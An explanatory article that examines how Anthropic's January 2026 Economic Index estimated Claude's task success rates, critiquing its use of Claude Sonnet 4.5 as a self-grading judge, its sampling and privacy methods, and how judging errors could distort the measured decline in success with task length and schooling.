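# How often Claude succeeds at tasks of different complexity: the January 2026 Anthropic Economic Index

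## What is the Anthropic Economic Index, and what did the January 2026 report add?

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports in which the AI company Anthropic tracks how people and businesses use Claude, its language model. In the fourth report, dated 15 January 2026, Anthropic (2026) gave its first systematic estimate of how often Claude succeeds at the tasks people give it. The estimated success rate fell as tasks grew more complex. Among requests that software sent to Claude directly, mostly for businesses, it fell from around 60% for tasks that would take a person less than an hour to roughly 45% for tasks of five hours or more. In ordinary chat, it fell much more slowly. Claude itself judged whether each task had succeeded by reading the records, so the figures are a model's estimates rather than checked results.

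The series began in February 2025 with the narrower question of what people use Claude for. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) sorted a million conversations by the kind of work they resembled. Computing and mathematical occupations accounted for 37.2% of the conversations, far more than any other group. In about 36% of occupations, people used Claude for at least a quarter of the job's tasks. They also recorded whether users handed a task over entirely or worked through it with Claude. Anthropic (2025) released more data in March and September 2025, adding a geographic breakdown and business traffic in September.

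The earlier releases showed that many people asked Claude to fix software, but not how often the software worked afterwards or how hard the requests were. Handa and colleagues conceded that their method ignored complexity, so a request for a basic omelette recipe could count towards a cook's work just as a professional's question would. The January 2026 report addresses both gaps, but Anthropic still cannot see what users do with Claude's answers after the conversation.

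### How a conversation becomes a work task

Anthropic sorts conversations by kind of work using O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. The database contains nearly 20,000 short task descriptions, each belonging to one or more occupations. Tasks are a more useful unit than jobs here because most jobs involve many tasks, and people may bring only a few of them to Claude.

To see how the matching works, suppose an analyst at a housing charity has a short program that should merge two lists of tenants but stops with an error. She pastes it into Claude and asks for a fix. The fixed program runs but drops some rows. She reports this, and Claude's next version works.

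Claude now has to find the O\*NET task that best fits this exchange. The full list is too long for it to read at once, so Handa and colleagues arranged the tasks in a tree, with 12 broad categories at the top, 474 narrower ones in the middle and the 19,530 tasks at the bottom. They converted each task description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, grouped descriptions with similar numbers, and had Claude propose broader categories and assign the descriptions to them.

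The matching starts by checking whether the conversation could involve an occupational task. If so, Claude chooses one of the broad categories, then a narrower category within it, then a single O\*NET task. Claude would place the analyst's conversation under information technology, then under programming and debugging, and would probably match it to the task of modifying software to correct errors. That was the most common task in November 2025, with 6% of Claude.ai conversations.

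It might also be assigned to another task, because O\*NET has a separate one for initial debugging, which includes reviewing code to find the source of a breakdown, and that would fit almost as well. When Handa and colleagues checked 150 conversations by hand, they judged the choice acceptable in 95.3% of cases at the top level of the task hierarchy and in 86% at the bottom. They also tried matching groups of similar conversations to tasks instead of single conversations. The two methods agreed closely on how much use fell to each broad occupational category (a correlation of at least 0.95) but only weakly on individual tasks, where one rank correlation was as low as 0.22.

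Misfiled conversations affect the success rates because Anthropic plots success against complexity using averages for each O\*NET task with at least 100 conversations. When a conversation is assigned to the wrong task, its success judgment and time estimate count toward that task's averages. These errors should therefore affect claims about a single task more than the general trend across thousands of tasks.

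A match also reveals nothing about the user's job. Someone who asks about their own diet may land on a dietitian's task.

### Two samples from one week

Anthropic drew two random samples of Claude usage from 13 to 20 November 2025. One contains a million conversations on Claude.ai, the chat service, from Free, Pro or Max accounts. The other contains a million records from Anthropic's API, which other software uses to call Claude. Each entry in the Claude.ai sample is a conversation, so a frequent user can appear several times. The sample also excludes the Team and Enterprise accounts that Anthropic sells to organisations, so a good deal of office chat is missing.

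A record means something different in each sample, which affects every later comparison between them. A Claude.ai record is a whole conversation. An API record is one prompt and one response, sometimes from the middle of a longer session, because nothing links API requests to earlier ones. On Claude.ai, the analyst's exchange would be a single record that ends with a working program. In the API sample, the faulty first repair and the good second one would be separate records, and either could be sampled without the other. A judge who saw only the first record would not see her complaint about the missing rows.

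Anthropic classed 74% of API records as work, compared with 46% of Claude.ai conversations. Computer and mathematical tasks made up nearly half of the API sample and about a third of the Claude.ai conversations. Claude estimated that tasks in the API sample would take a person working alone an average of 1.7 hours, compared with 3.1 hours for those in Claude.ai conversations.

Most of this traffic went to Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Anthropic's summary of the report, and the week fell just before the release of the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. By November 2026, when Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2, Sonnet had reached version 5.5 and ranked below both Opus 5.5 and Fable. The success rates therefore come mostly from a model well behind those of late 2026.

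### Counting conversations without reading them

Users tell Claude a lot about their work and private lives, and two million records are too many for people to read, so Anthropic has Claude read them within a system named Clio. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) explains the system's design. Claude answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted or which language they wrote in. Clio groups conversations with similar answers, and Claude writes a title and a summary for each group. Analysts see the groups but not the conversations. The Economic Index uses O\*NET tasks instead of these groups.

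The process has several privacy safeguards. Claude has instructions to leave private details out of both its answers and the group summaries. Clio discards groups that are too small. A model then reads the remaining summaries and removes any that still contain private information.

For the January 2026 report, Anthropic required every published cell, such as a country or one task within one country, to include at least 15 conversations from at least 5 different accounts. The minimum was 500 conversations and 250 accounts for groups that Clio builds from users' requests without reference to O\*NET. This protection leaves out uncommon uses. Just over 3,000 of the nearly 20,000 O\*NET tasks appear in the Claude.ai data, and a task that only a handful of people bring to Claude has no success rate of its own.

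Clio sorts conversations by topic fairly accurately. Tamkin and colleagues tested it on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, and it put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Reviewers who compared 200 real conversations with Claude's summaries found 96% of the summaries accurate. The errors came mainly from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some of the requests. These results are evidence that Claude can tell what a conversation is about, but the tests did not cover the harder judgement of whether the task in it succeeded.

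An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private data in the final groups. The audit is not a mathematical guarantee of privacy, and Tamkin and colleagues write that formal methods such as differential privacy are difficult to apply to free text. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a later independent paper, examines how private information might be extracted from such summaries. For safety investigations, Anthropic runs Clio without the minimum group sizes, and authorised staff can trace the results to accounts. A few of them may read conversations flagged for breaking the company's rules.

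The same arrangement limits what outsiders can check. They can download the totals, but they cannot read the conversations to judge for themselves whether Claude succeeded. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a partial remedy, a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies of Claude use and did their own analysis, though Anthropic still collected the data.

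### The five primitives

O\*NET categories are too coarse to show how demanding a request was. Anthropic gives the example of debugging, which can mean fixing one small function or reworking an entire codebase. The January 2026 report therefore adds five basic measures of use, which Anthropic calls "primitives" and produces by asking Claude the same questions about every record.

Anthropic's *Data Documentation* (2026) lists the nine measures behind the five primitives. The table paraphrases the questions and gives invented answers for the analyst's conversation. The averages beside them are real, cover 999,875 Claude.ai conversations, and come from the PDF edition, *The Anthropic Economic Index report* by Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026).

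| Primitive | What Claude estimates | Analyst's conversation (invented) | Claude.ai average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | Time a competent person would need without AI | 2 hours | 3.1 hours |
| | Time a person needs with AI | 15 minutes | 15.4 minutes |
| | Whether the conversation contains one task or several | One | 9% contain several |
| Human and AI skills | Whether the user could have done the task without Claude | Yes | 88% yes |
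| | Years of schooling needed to understand the prompt | 13 | 12.2 |
| | Years of schooling needed to understand Claude's response | 13 | 12.2 |
| Use case | Work, coursework or personal | Work | 46% work, 19% coursework, 35% personal |
| AI autonomy | How far the user leaves decisions to Claude, from 1 to 5 | 3 | 3.4 |
| Task success | Whether Claude completed the task | Yes | 67% yes |

Autonomy is different from the older distinction between handing a task over to Claude and working on it jointly. Anthropic gives the example of a request to translate a paragraph into French, where the user delegates the whole job but Claude has very little to decide.

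Anthropic uses "complexity" in two ways in the report. In the list of primitives, it covers time and the number of tasks, while the schooling needed to understand a prompt comes under skills. Later, Anthropic calls prompt schooling its core measure of task complexity and plots success against both schooling and time. A task can rank high on one and low on the other, as when a simple clerical job takes hours but needs little education.

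The January 2026 report took its two time estimates, with small changes, from an earlier Anthropic study of productivity. The measure of success was new, and Anthropic gives two reasons for adding it. Nobody can automate a task with Claude if Claude mostly fails at it. The success rate also affects how many attempts a task will take, and therefore its cost, when Claude succeeds some of the time.

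METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in 2025 that success rates fall as tasks get longer, using a fixed set of tasks that it assigned to the models. Anthropic cites that work, along with a related score by Tomlinson and colleagues for how applicable AI is to different occupations. Anthropic added a systematic measure of success on its own traffic, covering tasks that users chose and extending well beyond programming. The fifth report, *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), built on the same primitives with data from 5 to 12 February 2026, which makes the November 2025 figures the baseline for the series.

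## How was success judged?

Claude Sonnet 4.5 read every record in the two samples and judged whether Claude had completed the task. In the chat sample, it was mostly judging answers it had written itself. Nobody ran the code, checked the facts or asked the users how things turned out.

### From a record to a success rate

Anthropic used Claude itself as the classifier, meaning software that sorts items into categories. Anthropic gave Claude a prompt with a question and used the answer Claude picked as the record's label.

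In the example of the charity analyst whose program dropped some of the tenants, Sonnet 4.5 receives the success question and her whole conversation, from the first error message to the version that works, including her complaint about the missing rows. If she then writes that the new version runs properly, Sonnet 4.5 will probably answer yes, and her conversation will count as a success for its O\*NET task. The task's success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of conversations matched to that task.

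Anthropic lists the questions in a table in the report and provides the full prompts in an online appendix. In its data documentation, Anthropic shortens the success question to whether the task was successfully completed.

The success measure is binary, as Anthropic says when it uses the measure again in *Learning curves*. A draft letter that needs two sentences changed must count as either a success or a failure. The released data include averages, medians and the spread of values for the time estimates, but only counts and percentages for success, so readers cannot tell how close a failed task came to succeeding or how confident each verdict was.

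The released data also includes a third label, "not classified". Anthropic uses it both for records that the classifier could not label and for groups too small to publish under the privacy rules. For example, if Claude marked 88 of a task's 100 conversations as successes and 12 as failures, the failures would appear as "not classified" because they fall below the minimum of 15 conversations. Anthropic calculates its published percentages by dividing successes by all conversations, which gives 88% here. Excluding the unclassified conversations first would give 100%.

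### How Anthropic chose and checked the question

Anthropic drafted several measures for concepts such as task complexity, compared Claude's answers with human ratings, reworked some measures and dropped those that did badly. For chat, a human researcher rated a small set of conversations in which users had sent feedback, because feedback gives the company permission to read the conversation. For the API, Anthropic used a mix of internal data and synthetic data created for the purpose. It acknowledges that neither set fully represents real traffic.

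Answers to a simple version of the success question matched the human ratings better than answers to a more detailed one. Anthropic doesn't explain why. Perhaps the model and the researcher interpreted the extra criteria differently.

Anthropic also tried the questions with and without chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. It kept chain-of-thought prompting for the two time estimates and for autonomy, where the technique substantially improved the results, but not for success. Sonnet 4.5 therefore judged success without first listing what the user had asked for and checking each item against what Claude delivered. This probably does not matter for a one-line request, but in a long conversation with six requirements, a judge could more easily overlook the one that Claude missed. A small test set may contain few such conversations.

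Anthropic says it is very confident in the measures' "directional accuracy", but that the classifiers may deviate somewhat from human ratings and nobody should treat any of the measures as exact. For example, if the measured success rate is higher for drafting emails than for planning taxes, directional accuracy means that Claude really does succeed more often at the emails, though both percentages may be off.

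Anthropic doesn't say how many chats the researcher rated, how often Claude agreed with the ratings, or whether the researcher rated the chats before seeing Claude's verdicts. The number of chats matters because the share of failures Claude misses can be estimated only from failed chats, and a small sample contains few of them. Suppose the researcher had rated 45 chats and found 30 successes and 15 failures. If Claude had missed 5 of the 15 failures, the best estimate would be that it misses 33% of failures, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 15% to 58%.

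The choice of chats could also make the classifier look more accurate than it is. People who send feedback probably feel strongly about the answer, so the set may have a higher share of clear successes and failures than ordinary traffic.

A larger set would not solve every problem, because the researcher also judged success by reading the conversation. The comparison tests whether Claude interprets a conversation as a person would. If an answer is plausible but wrong, and the user's feedback doesn't reveal the error, the researcher and Claude may both accept it, and their agreement would then count as evidence that the classifier works.

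Anthropic offers no outside benchmark for Claude's judgments of success, but it did compare two other primitives with outside data. Claude's time estimates, which Anthropic first used in a study of 100,000 chats, correlate with the time that software engineering tasks actually took. Its estimates of the schooling needed to understand a prompt are higher for occupations in which more workers have a degree.

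The January 2026 Anthropic Economic Index argues that its primitives relate to one another in intuitive and consistent ways, which suggests that they capture something real. Claude's lower success on requests that need more specialised knowledge is one such relationship. But it would be a weak argument for the success measure in particular, because a judge that was stricter on requests that looked difficult would produce the same pattern even if Claude did equally well on everything.

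Anthropic expects the strongest validation to come from labour-market data, and points out that economists have already used an earlier measure from the series in that way. That measure was the split between automation and augmentation, so its use provides little evidence about the measure of success.

### What the judge cannot see

Sonnet 4.5 judges success from the conversation alone, so it can miss errors that people discover later. If the analyst didn't notice the missing rows, she might copy the first repaired program and thank Claude, and the conversation would look like a success. It would still look like one if, three weeks later, she found that forty tenants had not received a letter about their rent and traced the problem to the missing rows.

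The judge can also mistake a success for a failure. For example, a user may take a half-finished spreadsheet formula, see how to complete it and leave without replying. She got what she needed, but the conversation ends with the task unfinished.

The best evidence in a conversation usually comes from the user, who may paste an error message, complain or say that the answer worked. Some kinds of work produce much more of this evidence than others. When a program crashes, the user notices at once and often comes back to report it, whereas a wrong sentence in a summary of a contract may go unnoticed for years. Claude could therefore appear less successful at programming than at giving advice even if it made equally many mistakes at both, because more of the programming mistakes would be reported in the conversations the judge reads.

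API records contain less of this evidence because each has only one prompt and one response. Without the analyst's complaint, Sonnet 4.5 would have to detect from the code that rows were lost, and it would have no confirmation from her that the second repair worked.

What counts as the task is also less clear. Anthropic explains in *Learning curves* that Claude Code, its tool for programming with AI agents, splits a coding job into smaller API calls, which the classifier labels as distinct tasks. By February 2026, Claude Code accounted for a large share of the API sample. The success rate for these calls can differ greatly from the success rate for whole jobs. If a job needs ten steps and each has a 95% chance of succeeding independently of the others, all ten succeed only about 60% of the time. But an agent may also make a mistake at one step and fix it at the next, so that the job succeeds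 even though a judge might fairly mark one of its calls as a failure.

The shift towards agents makes the problem harder. In its report on usage in spring 2026, Anthropic (2026) says that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, Anthropic's product for longer office tasks, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. A judge reading such a Claude Code session may find no reaction from the user.

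Anthropic also added a classifier that labels what each conversation produced, such as a report, an explanation or a piece of code, and found some such output in 93% of chat and Cowork conversations. The classifier does not assess the quality of that output. A new survey links the answers of about 9,700 people to their use of Claude, but it covers how they see AI affecting their work and does not check whether individual tasks were judged correctly.

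### How far can a language model be trusted as a judge?

Researchers often use one language model to grade another, and some add safeguards that Anthropic's classifier lacks. *ALRM* (2026), a study of language models that control robots, uses three judge models from different companies and takes the majority score. To reduce possible bias, none of the judges is among the models being tested. Each judge receives the instruction, a correct sequence of actions and the tested model's sequence. It gives two points if the tested model completed every part of the instruction and one point if it got some parts right but others wrong.

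Sonnet 4.5 judged success without a correct answer to compare with, a score for partial success or a second judge, and it was usually grading its own answers. Some of this is hard to avoid. *ALRM* uses 56 instructions with known solutions, but a million private conversations have none, and Anthropic could hardly send its users' chats to a competitor's model. It could, however, have compared the verdicts of several Claude models. Anthropic says it had previously found modest differences when different models classified the same material, but that finding predates the success measure.

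A model that grades its own answers may favour them because they resemble what it would write. It may also miss its own mistakes. If Sonnet 4.5 gets a tax rule wrong when it answers a question, it will probably get it wrong again when it judges the answer, and so pass the mistake even without favouritism. Using a different judge, as in *ALRM*, should help with both problems, but it doesn't show how large either one is. Anthropic gives no estimate for Sonnet 4.5.

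The judge can read what happened after the answer, which gives it an advantage over the model that wrote it. For example, an error message in the user's next turn can expose a mistake in the code that Sonnet 4.5 would have missed. This helps in chat, but not with a single API record.

*How are AI agents used?* (2026) gives more direct evidence on how well Claude matches material to work tasks. It uses the same model, Sonnet 4.5, to match software tools that AI agents can call with tasks in O\*NET. Fourteen people with postgraduate training in machine learning did part of the matching themselves without seeing the model's choices. At the broadest level of the task hierarchy, they agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on 74% of the individual tools and 78% of the servers, which are bundles of tools. Handa and colleagues instead asked whether choices the model had already made were acceptable, and found that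 95.3% were at the top level of their hierarchy. The materials differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but people may well be readier to accept an answer if they see it first.

Percentages like these also include agreement by luck. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance would produce. In *How are AI agents used?*, kappa was 0.57 for the tools but only 0.32 for the servers, even though raw agreement was higher for the servers. This can happen when most items belong to a few categories, because two people guessing would then often agree.

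The same problem would arise with success. If a researcher and Claude each marked 67% of chats as successful at random, they would agree on about 56% of them. An agreement rate of 75% would therefore seem good but correspond to a kappa of about 0.43. A judge that marked every chat as successful would agree with the researcher 67% of the time while identifying no failures.

Claude's answers can also depend on how researchers present the question. *The Delegation Divide* (2026) used two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, to rate how far people could delegate work tasks to AI agents. Each model rated the same tasks in batches of 25 and one at a time. Agreement between the two sets of ratings (kappa) was only 0.60 for Sonnet and 0.56 for Haiku, below the minimum of 0.80 that the researchers had set in advance, so they abandoned batching.

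Yes-or-no judgments of conversations may be more consistent than ratings of abstract tasks. Still, Anthropic found that a simple question about success performed differently from a complex one, which also suggests that the success rate depends partly on how Anthropic asked. Neither of these studies tested whether Claude can tell success from failure. That is arguably harder than matching a tool to a task, because the text may not contain the evidence needed.

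### How judging errors change the measured rate

Two numbers describe how well a judge performs. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes. Specificity is the share of real failures that it marks as failures. If *p* is the true success rate, then:

measured rate = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

The first part counts the successes that the judge labels correctly, and the second counts the failures that it labels as successes. Anthropic has not published either number for Sonnet 4.5, so the values below are invented.

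If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 rates 1,000 conversations on easy tasks, of which 700 really succeeded, it passes 630 of the successes and 90 of the 300 failures. The measured success rate is 72%, close to the true 70% only because the 90 failures it passes nearly offset the 70 successes it rejects. The table shows what happens on harder tasks.

| Tasks | True success rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Measured rate |
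|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 70% | 0.9 | 0.7 | 72% |
| Harder, equally good judge | 50% | 0.9 | 0.7 | 60% |
| Harder, judge misses more failures | 40% | 0.9 | 0.5 | 66% |
| Harder, judge misses more successes | 70% | 0.7 | 0.7 | 58% |

With an equally good judge, a true fall of 20 points appears as a fall of 12. The formula shows why if one rearranges it:

measured rate = (1 − specificity) + *p* × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

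The last bracket equals 0.6 for this judge, so a real change of 10 points appears as 6. The direction of the change is still right as long as sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1 and are the same for all tasks. Under those conditions, directional accuracy is enough to show that success falls with complexity, but not by how much. If this invented judge had produced the API rates of around 60% for the shortest tasks and 45% for the longest, the true rates would be 50% and 25%.

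It would be a bigger problem if the judge got worse as tasks got harder. In the third row, Claude's true success rate falls by 30 points from easy to hard tasks, but the measured rate falls by only 6 because the judge passes half of the failures on hard tasks. This could happen because when Sonnet 4.5 cannot solve a problem, it often cannot spot the flaw in a failed attempt either. The slight decline that Anthropic measured in chat might therefore hide a much steeper one.

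The last row shows the opposite error. Claude does just as well on the harder tasks, but the judge marks more of its good work as failed, so measured success drops 14 points when actual success hasn't changed. This could happen in the API sample if longer jobs are more often split into pieces and the judge marks a sound intermediate step as incomplete. Blind spots would affect the API sample too, so the two errors would bias the trend in opposite directions, and it's impossible to tell from the published figures which is larger. Errors in Claude's estimates of task length would make the trend even less clear.

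A bigger sample reduces the error from chance but not the judge's errors. For a task with 100 conversations and a 67% success rate, the margin of error from chance is about 9 points either way. With a million conversations, it shrinks to about a tenth of a point. But if the judge marks three in ten failures as successes, grading more conversations won't lower that rate.

If Anthropic published the sensitivity and specificity of its judge, readers could calculate the true success rate from the measured one. For now, they can only assume values and see what true rate the measured 67% for Claude.ai would imply. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the true rate would be about 62%. With the same sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, it would be about 43%. If the judge were strict, with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9, the true rate would be 95%. To correct the trend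 as well as the average, readers would need both numbers separately for short and long tasks, and for chat and the API.

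## How often did Claude succeed overall, and on what kinds of work?

Sonnet 4.5 judged that Claude succeeded in 67% of Claude.ai conversations and 49% of API records from November 2025. Appel and colleagues' summary that Claude succeeds on most tasks is therefore true of the Claude.ai sample but narrowly untrue of the API sample.

Both figures are averages over records, so common requests affect them most. The ten most common O\*NET tasks made up 24% of Claude.ai conversations and 32% of API records. Correcting errors in software accounted for one API record in ten, so Claude's results on that task strongly affect the API average.

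### Software and everyday life

Appel and colleagues profile two of the groups of Claude.ai conversations that Clio formed from users' requests. One covers developing, debugging and optimising software, and the other covers personal life management and everyday tasks. In the table, human-only time is the estimated time a person would need without AI.

| | Software development | Personal life management | All Claude.ai |
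|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 147,984 | 26,460 | 999,875 |
| Success rate | 61% | 78% | 67% |
| Human-only time | 3.3 hours | 1.8 hours | 3.1 hours |
| Time with AI | 15.8 minutes | 14.7 minutes | 15.4 minutes |
| Prompt schooling | 13.8 years | 9.1 years | 12.2 years |
| User could have done it alone | 82% | 96% | 88% |
| Work use | 64% | 17% | 46% |

The software tasks were only about 12 minutes longer than the average task, which can hardly explain why Claude's success rate on them was 6 points lower. The software requests stood out more for the knowledge they required, and Appel and colleagues conclude that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that need specialised knowledge and that users could not easily do alone. But two groups are weak evidence for a general rule, especially since Appel and colleagues chose them as a contrast and they also differ in how often the request was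 for work.

Some of the 17-point difference between the groups may come from the judging, since users probably report faulty code more readily than bad everyday advice. Suppose Claude really succeeded at 60% of the tasks in both groups, and the judge recognised 90% of the successes in each. If the judge also caught 82% of the failures in software but only 40% of those in everyday tasks, the measured rates would be 61% and 78%, as in the table. These detection rates are invented, and such a large difference in catching failures may be unlikely, but a smaller one would still exaggerate how much better Claude does at everyday tasks.

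Software also accounts for only a modest part of Claude's failures in chat. Roughly 330,000 conversations in the sample did not count as successes, and about 58,000 of those were software conversations. Excluding software would raise the Claude.ai average success rate only from 67% to about 68%.

Appel and colleagues mention a few tasks on which Claude does well, but they give no figures for them and do not rank tasks by success rate. One is reading data from source documents and entering it, which is the largest task of data entry workers. Two others are radiologists' tasks, interpreting diagnostic images and writing reports on them. The radiology examples need some caution because the request may come from a patient asking about a scan.

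The counts Anthropic released are enough to rank tasks by success rate, but the top and bottom places would be unreliable. For a task with 15 conversations, the smallest number Anthropic publishes, the margin of error is about 24 percentage points either way. With thousands of tasks to rank, some rare ones would come first or last by luck. The most common chat task, correcting errors in software, has about 60,000 conversations and a margin of less than half a point.

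### Why was the API rate lower?

Claude's success rate was 18 percentage points lower on the API than on Claude.ai, even though the API tasks look easier by several of Anthropic's measures. A person working without AI would need an average of 1.7 hours for the API tasks, compared with 3.1 hours for the Claude.ai tasks, and success falls as tasks get longer. API users were also less likely to bring tasks they could not have done themselves, and they left fewer decisions to Claude.

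The API sample contained more coding than the Claude.ai sample, but not enough to account for the 18-point gap in success rates. Appel and colleagues put computer and mathematical tasks at 46% of API records and 34% of Claude.ai conversations in one chapter, and at 52% and 36% in another, without explaining the discrepancy. Even if Claude had failed at every coding task and succeeded at everything else on both platforms, the wider difference would have lowered the API average by only 16 points. If coding tasks in general had the 61% success rate of the software group, which is a more realistic assumption, the extra coding would lower the average by only one or two points.

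Work made up 74% of API records and 46% of Claude.ai conversations, and this difference could matter more. The software and life-management groups differ by 47 points in their share of work and by 17 points in success. If work explained all of that difference in success, the API's additional 28 points of work would lower its success rate by about 10 points. That is probably an overestimate, since the two groups also differ in the knowledge they require, and it would still leave 8 points unexplained.

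Office and administrative tasks were more common in the API sample than in chat (15% against 8%), while teaching and coursework tasks were less common (4% against 16%). Appel and colleagues give no success rates for these categories, so it is unclear whether these differences would raise or lower the average success rate.

A more likely explanation is that an API record contains one attempt, while a conversation may contain several. Appel and colleagues suggest that chat users benefit from being able to clarify requests and correct Claude. In 64% of API records, the user gave Claude a task with little back-and-forth, compared with 32% of Claude.ai conversations.

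The difference in counting could explain the entire gap even if Claude were no better in chat. Suppose its first answer succeeded 49% of the time on both platforms, and a second attempt after a failure was just as likely to work. If 72% of chat users whose first answer failed asked once more, 67% of conversations would end in success. Real second attempts are not independent of the first, but the example shows how much the success rate can depend on whether one counts answers or conversations. Some of the gap may also come from the judge misclassifying isolated API records.

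For the same reason, 49% is not the share of automated business jobs that Claude completes. Typical API requests include writing personalised sales emails, sorting incoming mail into set categories and booking appointments. A company that uses Claude to sort thousands of emails a day would probably notice if half of them were sorted wrongly. Some of the apparent failures may be useful intermediate steps, or calls that the company's software can cheaply repeat.

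API customers may also have used weaker models for some of this work. Appel and colleagues do not break the success rates down by model. In Anthropic's February 2026 data, the share of use going to Opus, its strongest class of models at the time, rose by 2.8 percentage points on the API and 1.5 in chat for every extra $10 in the hourly wage of the people who normally do the task. Businesses that pay for each call have a reason to send simple jobs to a cheaper model. If they were already doing so in November, their choice of models would explain some of the gap.

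### Has the overall rate changed?

*Learning curves*, Anthropic's report on February 2026, compares several primitives with their November values. The comparison covers prompt schooling, autonomy, the two time estimates and whether users could have done the task alone, but not success.

The February rate for Claude.ai can still be estimated from a different table in the same report, which Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026) reproduces. The table gives success rates of 73.1% for people who had signed up at least six months earlier and 66.7% for newer users, and PPC Land, a marketing news site, gives the same figures. The overall rate must lie between the two, depending on how many conversations each group contributed.

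Prompts needed an average of 11.5 years of schooling for newer users, 12.3 for longer-standing users and 11.9 overall, so each group must have contributed about half of the conversations. The shares of work and personal use point to roughly the same split. That puts the February success rate at about 70%, some three points higher than in November.

Better models may be part of the reason. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 just after the November sample and Opus 4.6 around the time of the February one. By February, Opus accounted for 51% of use on paid Claude.ai accounts.

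But the requests had also changed. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%. The sample week was during the winter break in some countries, and PPC Land notes that Anthropic's Super Bowl advertising had just brought in many first-time users. If personal conversations in general succeeded as often as those about life management, the increase in personal use alone would have added about one percentage point to the overall success rate.

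Changing the classifier can also change the success rate. Anthropic had already replaced Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 4.5 as its classifier between the September 2025 and January 2026 reports. Even a slightly more lenient classifier could produce a three-point rise.

We can't estimate a February rate for the API in the same way, because the split between newer and longer-standing users covers only chat. The main text of the June 2026 report, which covers usage in spring, gives no success rate for either platform. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's online dashboard for the index still listed 26 June as its last update. The November 2025 averages therefore remain the clearest published figures for both platforms.

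### What the 93% in the June report measures

The higher figure in the June report, 93%, is the share of chat and Cowork conversations that produced some output, not a new success rate. Anthropic calls this output an "artifact", whether it appears in the chat window or as a separate file. Claude sorted the artifacts into more than 30 categories, and the most common were explanations (17% of conversations), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%).

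The classifier does not measure quality, so the charity analyst's conversation would have counted toward the 93% even if she had complained about the first repaired program and given up. A judge who read her complaint should have marked the task as a failure.

Some press coverage blurred this distinction. The summary above Free Press Journal's agency story, *AI Adoption Soars as Anthropic Report Highlights Productivity Gains, Learning Benefits* (2026), says 93% of conversations produced "useful outcomes". The story itself uses the more accurate phrase "tangible outputs".

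The two measures can differ widely. If Claude's success rate in spring was still about 70%, then at least 23% of conversations produced an output without completing the task. The June report comes closer to measuring quality with its survey of Claude users, 69% of whom said AI had improved the quality of their work. But they were describing their work in general, and could say this even if they discarded many of Claude's answers.

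## How does success change as tasks become more complex?

Claude's success rate fell as tasks became more complex, but the size of the drop depended on the measure of complexity and the platform. On Claude.ai, the success rate was 70% for tasks whose prompts need less than a high-school education and 66% for those at college level. As tasks got longer, success fell from around 60% to roughly 45% in the API sample, and far more slowly on Claude.ai.

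Anthropic also calculates that Claude would succeed half the time on tasks 3.5 hours long through the API and about 19 hours long on Claude.ai, though the 19-hour figure is extrapolated beyond the range of the data.

### From records to trend lines

The trends are based on the average for each O\*NET task with at least 100 records, so the roughly 60,000 chats about correcting software errors form a single data point.

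To plot success against length, Anthropic sorted the tasks from shortest to longest and divided them into 20 equal groups. Each dot shows the average length and success rate of one group, so the leftmost dot represents the shortest 5% of tasks. Anthropic drew a straight line of best fit for each platform, and did the same for schooling.

Grouping tasks makes a trend easier to see, but it hides how much success rates vary from task to task. The dots could lie close to the line even if Claude succeeded at some three-hour tasks 30% of the time and at others 90%. Anthropic reports no margin of error for the slopes or for the 3.5-hour figure.

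A trend across tasks can also differ from the trend within them. Suppose half of all bookkeeping requests take 1 hour and succeed 80% of the time, while the other half take 5 hours and succeed 40% of the time. Half of legal research requests take 3 hours and succeed 80% of the time, while the other half take 7 hours and succeed 40% of the time. Within each task, four extra hours lower the success rate by 40 percentage points. But bookkeeping averages 3 hours, legal research averages 5, and both succeed 60% of the time, so a graph of task averages would show no decline. Different numbers could make the decline look too steep.

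Anthropic could check this by comparing individual conversations within the same task to study task length, as it did in *Learning curves* to study experienced users.

The time for each O\*NET task is a mean, according to the data documentation, so a few very long requests can raise it. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), the study that introduced the time estimates, used each task's median. It put the average at 1.4 hours, compared with 3.1 hours for Claude.ai in the January report. The studies used different samples, but if a few long requests explain much of the difference, most requests in a task that averages 3.5 hours would take much less time.

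### Prompts that need more schooling

Anthropic reports that Claude succeeds at 70% of tasks below high-school level, such as answering basic questions about products, and 66% of college-level tasks, such as developing analysis plans. These levels are at least four years of schooling apart, so the success rate falls by an average of at most one percentage point per extra year.

The contrast between software development and personal life management is much steeper. Their prompts differ by 4.7 years of schooling and their success rates by 17 points, or 3.6 points per year, so most of that gap must come from something other than schooling.

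Prompt schooling is also a weak measure of difficulty, because it measures the education needed to understand the prompt rather than to do the task. Most teenagers could understand a request to find the two prime numbers that multiply to a given 200-digit number, but the calculation is enormous. Understanding a request to correct the spelling in an article on protein folding takes much more education, even though the task is easy.

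Anthropic's data documentation defines the measure as the education "required for the task". But in its June 2026 report, Anthropic more accurately calls it a reading level and notes that prompts are often terse and informal.

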